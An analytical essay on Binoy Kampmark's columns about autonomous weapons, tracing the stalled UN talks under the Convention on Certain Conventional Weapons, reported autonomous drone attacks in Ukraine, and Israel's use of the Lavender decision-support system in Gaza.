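# Binoy Kampmark on Autonomous Weapons and the Stalled UN Talks

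## Who is Binoy Kampmark, and what are the UN talks about?

Binoy Kampmark is a political commentator and an academic at RMIT University in Melbourne. He wrote articles in 2024 and 2026 about the use of artificial intelligence to find and kill people in war. Both are part of a longer debate over autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated them. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots. States have been discussing them at the United Nations for thirteen years and still have no binding rules, as Overton (2026) noted in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*.

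Binoy Kampmark is a senior lecturer in the School of Global, Urban and Social Studies at RMIT University, according to the university's website. Kampmark teaches legal and dispute studies and researches the overlap between law, international relations and history. An author note in The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, also lists a Commonwealth scholarship at Selwyn College, Cambridge. RMIT named Kampmark its Academic Media Star of the Year every year from 2010 to 2013, and the commentary has not slowed since. In 2026, Pearls and Irritations, an Australian policy site, published Kampmark's articles on a South Australian election, the AUKUS submarine pact and the Iran war. This background does not include weapons engineering or computing. Kampmark's articles on military AI are opinion columns in which Kampmark passes judgement on other people's reporting and official statements.

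Kampmark's column *Death By Algorithm*, published in April 2024 on the New Zealand news site Scoop, condemns Israel's use of AI to pick targets in Gaza as "a technologically advanced form of mass murder". Kampmark published *Autonomous weapons and killer robots: new warnings, old habits* in the e-journal On Line Opinion on 8 September 2026. It contrasts the latest UN and Red Cross warning with armies' continued faith in these weapons, and concludes that the campaign against them has achieved little recently.

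Kampmark seems to have come to the subject through Gaza. Earlier columns on weapons, such as those in the Australian paper Green Left, attacked purchases like the HIMARS rocket launcher as a waste of public money. No column from before 2024 on armed robots, drones or military AI has come to light. The vocabulary changes between the two articles. In 2024 Kampmark wrote of "autonomous systems" while discussing Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people as suspected militants. In 2026 Kampmark called Lavender "an AI decision-support system", which is more accurate.

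### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A common definition of autonomous weapons comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2024 essay in favour of a treaty, quotes it: such weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person launches the weapon or switches it on, its sensors collect data about the surroundings, and software compares the data with a target profile, a general description such as the heat and outline of a tank. The weapon strikes if the data fit the profile and otherwise holds fire. The person therefore does not choose, and may not know, the particular target or the exact time and place of the attack.

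A weapon counts as autonomous only if its targeting is autonomous. A paper from the Oxford Martin School distinguishes this from autonomy in navigation. A drone that steers itself around a hill but waits for a human to fire is autonomous only in navigation. The category is not especially futuristic. According to the same paper, a landmine could qualify because it blows up whoever steps on it.

Software that searches for its own targets is new. On 6 July 2026, a group of Russian drones flew at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without any control from their operators. According to Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, developers had trained the drones to find fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded close to three people who were running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of such weapons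 against civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years before, probably the first time that autonomous drones had killed anyone. The 2024 essay had found no verified use of such weapons, so it is now out of date on that point.

People operating a remotely piloted drone make the decision to attack, which the Zaporizhzhia drones made themselves. When an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Iraq in January 2020, people had chosen the target and the time. "Drones do have human oversight," the Associated Press wrote in a report quoted by Common Dreams (2013), whereas killer robots decide on the spot without orders.

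A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, and people approve them before anyone fires. The Pentagon's first focused military use of AI, in 2017, was of this kind. According to The Nation (2026), it was meant to relieve drone pilots by having software search their video footage for signs of enemy hideouts. Lavender is also a decision-support system. The Geneva talks are about weapons that attack by themselves, so much of what Kampmark writes about Gaza concerns a related problem rather than the weapons a treaty would cover.

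### What a treaty would ban and what it would regulate

The proposal with the broadest support would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Few of the governments that want a treaty want to outlaw them all. The ICRC backs the proposal, and so does Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in 2012 and launched its campaign in 2013.

One ban would cover weapons whose behaviour the user cannot adequately predict or understand or, in the campaigners' wording, weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control. The other would cover weapons designed or used to target people. The ICRC was still asking for both bans in August 2026, as The Citizen reported in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026). Other autonomous weapons, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, would stay legal, with limits on how long, over what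 area and on what scale they may operate. The reason for the limits is that a commander has to judge at launch whether the attack will be lawful, and the longer and farther the weapon then roams, the more can change. For example, a bus may drive into the area, or a soldier may surrender.

Meaningful human control means, roughly, that a person must understand a use of force, judge it and be able to stop it, though the exact content is disputed. The 2024 essay cites the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for the view that the necessary measures vary with the context. This view is sensible as engineering but awkward as law, because each army can say that its own context required less control.

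Two arguments support the ban on targeting people. In a late 2021 briefing paper, Human Rights Watch argued that the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and that recognising surrender requires interpreting conduct, gestures and local customs, which machines cannot do. That argument weakens if machines get better at this. The ethical argument is that attacking someone because sensor data match a profile treats that person as a data point, however accurate the match.

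India, Russia and the United States maintained in 2021 that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. Human Rights Watch replied that the Geneva Conventions assume only humans will apply force, and that disagreement over what the existing rules require is a reason to write clearer ones. Otherwise, some states may build weapons that others consider illegal.

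Both sides can find support in the Ukrainian cases. The Bakhmut swarm hunted soldiers, so the second ban would clearly cover it. The Zaporizhzhia drones killed three civilians, but they were looking for fuel canisters, so a ban on weapons that target people would not cover them. A treaty could cover them only through the first ban or the limits on all other weapons. Moffett thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably already a war crime, which is close to what opponents of new law say. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues, according to a summary by the Asser Institute (2026), a legal research centre in The Hague, that current proposals concentrate on keeping human control and do too little about who answers for a death when that control is absent.

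### How one objection stops a negotiation

States discuss these questions under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text holds general provisions and whose protocols each ban or restrict a particular kind of weapon. States choose which protocols to accept and can add new ones. In 1995 they adopted Protocol IV, which banned blinding lasers before armies had brought them into use. Human Rights Watch offers this as a precedent for autonomous weapons. It does show that the CCW can produce a ban, but the drones, unlike the lasers in 1995, are already flying.

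Delegations from the member states do the detailed work on autonomous weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts, where they discuss definitions and draft text. The Group cannot open treaty negotiations without a mandate from the member states, who can give one at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. The seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026.

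All these bodies decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. Suppose that 127 of the 128 members want a protocol on autonomous weapons and one does not. The Group first has to agree on a report. If the one delegation rejects a sentence that recommends negotiations, the chair can soften the sentence, delete it, or close the session without an agreed report. The others may still put a draft mandate before the Review Conference. When the president asks for objections, the one delegation objects, and the draft fails without a vote. The president then looks for wording that the objector can accept, which tends to be a mandate for more discussion.

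The objecting state does not have to propose anything. If the conference reaches no agreement, the law stays as it was, which is what the objector wanted. If the mandate had gone through, an objection could have blocked the finished protocol too.

This is an odd power, because a new protocol binds only the states that accept it. The objector could stay out and let the others proceed, but by blocking, it prevents them from making a rule among themselves inside the CCW. The case for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks, and a treaty without them might bind mostly countries that have no such weapons.

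States that lose patience with the talks can negotiate elsewhere. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and willing governments can also negotiate on their own, as they did for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Human Rights Watch credits that treaty with restraining even states that haven't joined it. In 2021 the group counted only one US cluster munition strike since the treaty's adoption, but in 2023 the United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine.

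### The talks from 2013 to the end of 2025

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged the Human Rights Council to impose a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics", as JURIST reported in *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). Stop Killer Robots, in its obituary of Heyns, credits his report with first bringing the issue to formal international attention. CCW members took up the issue later that year and held informal expert meetings from 2014. The Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2017, and in 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

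The sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the first big test. At the Group's autumn session, at least 20 individual states had argued for new law, as had the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc made up mainly of developing countries. India, Russia and the United States opposed it. China took no clear position on whether existing law was adequate. The supporters would have had a good chance of winning a mandate to negotiate under majority voting, but the conference required consensus and ended without one. The Group went on meeting.

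In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric jointly asked states to open negotiations on a binding treaty, with both prohibitions and restrictions, and to finish by 2026. CCW members responded the next month by giving the Group a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudicing its nature". That wording allowed for either a treaty or a non-binding political declaration. Stop Killer Robots read the mandate as permission to keep gathering ideas.

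The General Assembly moved more easily, passing its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, that winter with 152 votes in favour. In practice, the resolution only put the subject on the next year's agenda and asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, so support for it is a poor guide to support for a treaty. The hesitation also extended beyond the largest military powers. Australia, Kampmark's country, told the Assembly in 2023 that the time for negotiating binding rules was "not yet ripe", and Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that Australia had been calling such proposals premature for a decade. Australia preferred voluntary measures such as an American declaration on responsible military use of AI.

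In April 2024 Austria brought 144 states to Vienna for what was then the largest meeting on autonomous weapons outside the UN, and in May 2025 the General Assembly held informal consultations in New York. The Group in Geneva spent both years on a draft that diplomats call the rolling text. At the end of 2025 its members had not agreed that the draft should become a treaty, and one year remained before the deadline that Guterres and Spoljaric had set. The Brussels Times reported in *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) that the two renewed their appeal in August 2026, after the first had led to no action.

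## Why does Kampmark think the warnings and the campaign have achieved so little?

Kampmark thinks the warnings and the campaign have achieved little because armies have already made up their minds about autonomous weapons. In the September 2026 article, Kampmark begins with the appeal António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric had issued two weeks earlier and quotes two officials who supported it in Geneva. Kampmark writes that "these are not remarkable warnings", because the UN and the ICRC had already asked for a treaty in 2023. Kampmark also calls Stop Killer Robots' description of itself, with its references to inherent dignity and overcoming systems of oppression, "fairly airy stuff", but grants that control, responsibility and accountability are central to the campaign. Kampmark concludes that the campaign "has not made much meaningful progress of late".

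Kampmark attributes the failure to the military's "unshakeable" faith in its machines. In Kampmark's view, people who ought to question a computer's output now accept its data uncritically. The examples, Israel's targeting in Gaza and the Pentagon's quarrel with the AI company Anthropic, have little to do with diplomacy. Kampmark moves straight from the coalition's website to the war in Gaza without discussing the Group of Governmental Experts, which had adopted its final report four days before the article came out. Even if Kampmark is right about armies, the article doesn't show how the campaign was doing.

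### The appeal of August 2026

In their 25 August appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict others. They did not call for a blanket ban, as an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) noted.

Kampmark quotes Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities division, on why unpredictability matters. After launch, soldiers may surrender, civilians may arrive, or the weapon may meet a situation nobody anticipated. An attacker has to limit the effects of an attack, and Gisel asked how anyone could limit what they cannot predict. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that many AI weapons are black boxes, and that machine-learning systems react to countless features of their surroundings. Good results on a test range are therefore weak evidence of how a weapon will behave on a city street.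 But predictability is a matter of degree, and artillery shells miss too, so a ban would need a threshold that states agree on.

Kampmark is right that little of this was new. Guterres called such weapons politically unacceptable and morally repugnant in May 2025, as Scoop reported in *‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant’*. Mélanie Régimbal, the UN's disarmament chief in Geneva, used the same phrase in August 2026. Between those dates, Guterres told the Security Council that humanity must not leave its fate to an algorithm, and Stop Killer Robots repeated the line to a General Assembly committee the next month.

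Kampmark could also have pointed out that the goal had become more modest. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric wanted states to finish a treaty by 2026. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots, in the briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), was asking states to start negotiations that year and finish them within another year.

Repeating a warning can be worthwhile at the right moment. The appeal came out just before the experts finished their report and twelve weeks before the Review Conference, when delegates were about to make a decision.

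### Had drones already killed people on their own?

Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans autonomously. Kampmark quotes the phrase near the start of the article without disputing it. According to Fortune, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons at that point. But journalists had reported on both of the Ukrainian attacks described earlier, near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia.

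The Bakhmut attack would have crossed the line, but the public evidence for it is fairly thin. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that AI had identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the chosen area after a launch. A drone maker has an obvious interest in describing drones this way. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also links to coverage in New Scientist and in Ars Technica, which called the attack a one-time test. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, machines had targeted and killed people about two years before Guterres and Spoljaric said this was close to happening.

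The evidence for Zaporizhzhia is better. Moffett gives the date and names the dead: Tetiana Bubynets (19), Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48). Moffett's account of the drones' software links to a New York Times report dated 24 August 2026, the day before the appeal. The Asser Institute adds that an Nvidia chip steered the drone. Such a chip makes autonomous flight plausible, but it cannot establish on its own that no operator was in contact when the drone exploded, which is much harder to confirm than the deaths.

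But these autonomous drones were looking for fuel canisters and killed people without targeting them, so the attack doesn't contradict the wording of the appeal. Only the Bakhmut report does, and it is the weaker of the two. Neither attack suggests that such weapons are common. In November, activists were still describing use in "select instances", with no widespread rollout, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

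All this makes Kampmark's complaint about the warnings somewhat stronger. They may have been late as well as repetitive.

### What the campaign has won

It is reasonable to call the sentences Kampmark quotes "fairly airy", but the campaigners' work is more concrete. Stop Killer Robots, which has more than 270 member organisations working in over 70 countries, says it wants a new international treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, and much of its work consists of arguing over clauses.

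In March 2026, for example, the expert group was reviewing the rolling text, one part of which listed measures that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked delegates to delete those words. They make the measures look like voluntary additions to the law, and deleting them would leave a list that negotiators could turn into law. In *Box V* (2026), a statement on another part of the draft, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the principle that people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. Kampmark calls both fundamental to the campaign, and by March they were in the draft.

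The campaign has also gained support from governments. In September 2025, 42 states declared in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria brought the total to 46 on 12 November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). By August 2026 the total was over 70, and Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of some kind of binding instrument. The campaign compiled these figures itself, and the 130 countries vary in their enthusiasm. The count of over 70 matters more because those governments have accepted a particular draft as a starting point. It grew by more than half in nine months, so Kampmark's "of late" is wrong if progress means persuading governments.

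Kampmark has a better case if achievement means rules. In a review of its work in 2025, Stop Killer Robots acknowledged that states still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system, let alone a binding framework. The draft also left out half of what Guterres and Spoljaric wanted. According to the August briefing, states in the expert group had not taken up a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and their increasing focus on compliance with existing law risked pushing meaningful human control into the background. On 3 December 2026 the ICRC was still arguing for that ban on its law and policy blog, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). The post called for states to "revisit" the idea, which suggests that it had dropped off the agenda.

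### The Geneva talks in 2026

The expert group had until September to finish its draft. According to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, planned to skip the usual general debate in March and go through the text box by box, and he urged delegations not to bring new ideas. At consultations before the March session, some participants had complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The appeal's other proposed ban, on unpredictable weapons, therefore also faced some difficulty.

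According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Turkey's delegate had called the set of elements "a significant achievement" and a solid basis for further work, according to another United Nations transcript. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the report as heavily watered down. Both descriptions could be fair, since the objectors had a chance to weaken each sentence before accepting it.

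Russia blocked the agenda of the seventh Review Conference on its first day, 16 November. That day Guterres told delegates from more than 120 countries by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to do it in one year.

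Løvold describes in detail how that plan shrank. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that diplomats have not agreed on. Somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a new draft appeared with the term "framework protocol". Hardly anyone could explain the term, since the CCW is already a framework treaty. Overnight the majority gave up one point after another. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol, and then that presumption was removed too.

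At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". The proposal no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the target date.

Russia was therefore the last to object, and Løvold holds the United States jointly responsible for weakening the text before that. This account should be treated with some caution because the final sessions were closed, some of the details are corridor talk, and Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which lobbies for stronger law. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News agrees on the outcome and cites activists who accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. It also gives a motive,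 which is that both countries want more freedom to develop the weapons.

Fortune (2021) named Britain, India and Israel as opponents alongside the United States and Russia. The 2026 accounts do not mention the first three, but this does not prove that they have changed their minds, because under the consensus rule a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another objects.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that states were putting off the problem for two more years. In 2021 states agreed only to go on talking, which the American delegate described as a "dream mandate". In 2023 they agreed to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now they are to produce the instrument. This is real progress, but the wording changes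 only slightly every two or three years, and a single state can still veto the instrument or keep it non-binding.

The conference bore out most of Kampmark's verdict ten weeks after Kampmark delivered it, but it fits less well with Kampmark's explanation. Military enthusiasm for autonomous weapons may be why Russia and the United States wanted to stop a treaty, but the consensus rule explains why two governments could frustrate a clear majority. Stop Killer Robots had persuaded most of the governments at the conference, but the rule also required the agreement of those it had not persuaded.

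### Ways around the consensus rule

The obvious alternative is the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October 2026, up from 156 a year earlier. These votes are good evidence that the world is not indifferent, but they have not led to negotiations. According to Stop Killer Robots, the 2025 resolution called on CCW members to complete the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiation". In effect, this sent the question back to the CCW, where a majority is not enough.

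A second way to start negotiations is through the CCW itself. Under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General then asks all the other members for their views. If a majority agrees, the UN has to convene a negotiating conference open to every state. The CCW has 128 members, so a majority is 65. According to Stop Killer Robots, 66 CCW members had declared themselves ready to negotiate by August.

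On paper, the supporters therefore already had one more government than they needed, but that is a very thin margin. A government may sign a statement of readiness assuming that Russia will block the negotiations anyway, then hesitate when its own answer could bring them about. Getting a conference to adopt a protocol over the objections of a major military power is also harder than convening one.

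The remaining option is to leave the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to do this. The argument is that an open failure in Geneva would free the willing majority from waiting for Russia and the United States. This argument has some force, but campaigners have made it before. After the sixth Review Conference failed in 2021, UNA-UK, a British pro-UN group, wrote that conditions resembled those that led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Five years later, supporters of a treaty were still trying to get a mandate from the CCW.

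The November decision may make hesitant governments less likely to leave. If the talks had collapsed completely, they would have had nothing to wait for. Now they have a process with a date in 2028, and a foreign ministry that does not want to annoy Washington can cite it as a reason to wait. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said the "empty agreement" would drag out discussions for years.

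Kampmark criticizes the appeal and the campaign but does not recommend in those passages that states vote in the General Assembly, invoke Article 8 or negotiate among themselves. Any of these would look inadequate under Kampmark's diagnosis. If the trouble is that armies believe in their machines, a treaty among countries willing to do without the weapons would leave the most committed armies free to carry on.

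## What does Kampmark take the war in Gaza to show about human control?

Kampmark takes the war in Gaza to show that a person's approval can be worthless as a check on a machine, and that the people who give it are still to blame. In the Scoop column *Death By Algorithm*, Kampmark argues that Israel's bombing has ended the "teasing illusion" that well-trained targeting systems will kill fighters and spare civilians. In Kampmark's account, Israeli officers relied on software instead of their own judgement, which gave its results "a fictional human credibility". Kampmark seems to mean that an officer's approval makes a target look like the product of human judgement, even if the officer exercised none.

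António Guterres said he was "deeply troubled" by reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in crowded residential areas. Kampmark answers that it might be better to speak of "willing, and reckless misidentification" by soldiers who accepted enormous civilian casualties. In the 2026 article, Kampmark instead finds "a misplaced optimism, and laziness" in the army's deference to its system. This is a different accusation, because reckless soldiers would have known the system might be wrong rather than believing it worked.

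### How the three systems fitted together

Nearly everything Kampmark says about the software comes from one investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which the Israeli news sites +972 and Local Call published on 3 April 2024. It drew on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

According to the officers, Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. (Kampmark's 2026 article calls this a scale of "significance", but someone with a high score may be a very junior militant.) The software learns what known operatives have in common and looks for the same features in everybody else.

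Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that the software probably uses positive unlabeled learning, a method in which only one kind of example in the training data is labelled. Here the labelled examples are suspected militants and everyone else's status is unknown, so the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. It suggests features that could raise a person's score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses, though civilians in a war zone also move and change phones.

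Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a target. B., a senior officer, told Abraham that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people to the list who look less like the known militants, which probably makes it less accurate.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, lists structures to attack, including tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details.

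In a typical attack on a junior operative, Lavender marked a man, an officer checked the name, and somebody entered it into the Where's Daddy? system. When the man's phone reached his home, usually at night, an officer marked the house for bombing, subject to a limit on civilian deaths. Three of the officers said the army used only unguided bombs on these junior targets, to save more expensive ones. Alongside this process, The Gospel supplied buildings as targets instead of names.

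### What the figures amount to

Kampmark repeats the investigation's figures mostly as published, but some are better supported than others. Four officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians. B. called that the peak and said the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. The figure of 20 seconds per target describes B.'s own routine, although other officers agreed that the only required check was whether the target was a man.

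The error rate of about 10 percent came from the army's own check. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. One officer said the army would accept killing up to 20 civilians along with one junior operative, and another put the limit at 15. B. said it started at 15, dropped to five after a week and then rose again.

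Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. These figures illustrate the scale and are not a count of strikes, since the investigation does not give the number of marked people the army attacked.

The 10 percent figure is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent because of sampling error alone. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a vague category. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

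Listening for a male voice during the 20-second check could rule out women but not civilian men, so it could not have caught most of the mistakes. According to B., most errors arose because a target had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

The army could have checked more carefully. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working ten-hour days would have needed 37 days to check the whole list. That would have greatly slowed the bombing, and one officer defended the shortcut by saying that junior militants did not justify the time. He was willing to accept the software's margin of error and the civilian deaths that came with it. Kampmark's word "reckless" fits this much better than "misplaced optimism" does.

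### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 and Local Call that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that its systems are "auxiliary tools", and that an analyst must independently verify every target under international law and the army's own directives. It also denied that there was a kill list. Kampmark quotes a similar denial from the Times of Israel, which describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. He dismisses the denial as the army's "default position". According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet. Fortune (2024) reported the military's statement that it does not strike when the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage.

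The claim that the army has no software for predicting who is a terrorist is hard to believe. In February 2023 Unit 8200's head of AI gave a talk on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. His slides showed it rating Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

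Whether analysts really verified the targets is harder to settle. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the two accounts partly agree. Both place a person between the software and the bomb, but they differ on what that person did. The testimony of six officers with first-hand knowledge is substantial evidence, but Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

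### Who made the decisions

If the officers are right, Kampmark has good reason to blame people. In earlier wars, the army had marked only a few dozen senior commanders for killing at home. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing this way, and turned to automation because the list had become too long for its staff. People also set Lavender's threshold and the limits on civilian deaths. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Human Rights Watch researcher Zach Campbell likewise says that the technology is a problem, but that how an army uses it is a human decision.

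"Laziness" is a poor description of the officers who did the checking, though. B. said that superiors shouted at them for more targets, and several sources said they had to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of fatigue, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer too much. The deference was mainly the choice of the commanders who designed the procedure. Junior officers did have some freedom, and one told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling.

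The software's design also matters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that Lavender's degree of automation lets operators leave the decision to the system, which limits the opportunities to contest that decision. Abraham told Democracy Now! that AI-based warfare "allows people to escape accountability". Kampmark's insistence on willing human misidentification is a useful answer to that, because it rules out the software as an excuse.

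Kampmark gets one detail wrong, and correcting it would strengthen his argument. *Death By Algorithm* describes the machine in the 2021 book as removing the need for human approval. But according to Abraham, both the book and the head of AI's lecture leave the decision to attack with a human. Unit 8200's leaders had promised human control, and the army kept a person in the process. By B.'s account, that person contributed "zero added value" beyond a stamp of approval.

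### Would a treaty on autonomous weapons cover Lavender?

Lavender is a decision-support system, so it would probably fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the organisations campaigning for one agree. In *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza*, Stop Killer Robots calls it "not an autonomous weapon" because a human separately decides on and carries out each strike. Human Rights Watch takes the same view of all the Israeli tools it examined. Andersin (2025), in *The use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the law of targeting*, also treats Lavender as a decision-support system.

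One objection is that this gives too much weight to a formality. If meaningful human control requires a person to understand an attack, judge it and be able to stop it, B. met only the last requirement. He did not have to know why Lavender had chosen a man, and he judged only whether the target was a man. If a treaty banned weapons that attack without human approval, an army could comply by having an operator press a button every 20 seconds, and the people being bombed would be no safer. On this view, a rule about control achieves nothing unless it covers the quality of the approval.

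It is a good argument about how to draft a treaty. But extending the rules to every targeting process with a weak human check would mean regulating staff work inside headquarters, which outsiders can hardly inspect. It would also give reluctant governments one more thing to object to.

Campaigners have therefore begun a separate effort on AI decision support. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for separate UN exchanges in Geneva that June, covers these systems and leaves autonomous weapons to the proposed treaty. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated" and that systems work at a speed and scale their users can cope with. These conditions address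 B.'s 20 seconds much more directly than a ban on autonomous weapons would.

Existing law also applies, requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Human Rights Watch argues that a military cannot adopt a faster method and then use the resulting time pressure as an excuse. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules because current law governs human decisions and is poorly suited to decisions made by machines. In Gaza, people made decisions at every stage, so a court would have people to question.

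### Does Gaza refute the case for precision?

Supporters of military AI argue that it could make war less deadly for civilians. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* summarises their argument that faster data processing and better pattern recognition might reduce human error and improve compliance with the law. RUSI accepts that machine learning could, in theory, help analysts combine many intelligence reports into a more accurate picture of a target. Supporters can add that an autonomous weapon does not panic and need not shoot first to protect itself.

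B. made a version of this argument from experience. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, but he added that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. Removing anger may prevent some revenge killings, but may also remove the reluctance that would have stopped other killings.

The war in Gaza does refute the idea that better identification is enough to protect civilians. One of the officers, A., gave the example of a house containing one operative and ten civilians. If Lavender's reported accuracy held over ten such strikes, nine would each kill an operative and ten civilians, and the tenth would kill a wrongly marked man and the ten people with him, for a total of 101 civilian deaths. With perfect identification, the army would have skipped the tenth house, and 90 civilians would still have died. The example is artificial, but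 it shows that most of the deaths would come from the decision to bomb family homes, which no improvement in Lavender's accuracy would change.

It is much less clear that Gaza refutes the case for autonomous weapons. The systems Kampmark describes were not autonomous weapons, and the bombs dropped on their targets were often unguided. A small drone that recognised one fighter and hit him in the street could kill far fewer people than a bomb dropped on his house. It might hit the wrong man, as Lavender's operators also did. Kampmark does not consider this possibility, and moves from "autonomous systems" in general to an Israeli system that depended on human approval.

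The death toll doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't separate strikes that began with Lavender from the rest. By the time the Lieber Institute published *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the UN's humanitarian office had recorded at least 64,656 Palestinians killed, including more than 18,000 children. We also don't know how the army would have bombed without Lavender. Officers told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so without automation it might have attacked fewer homes, but it might also have bombed more crudely. One officer disliked targeting junior operatives but found it "more ethical" than destroying high-rises for deterrence.

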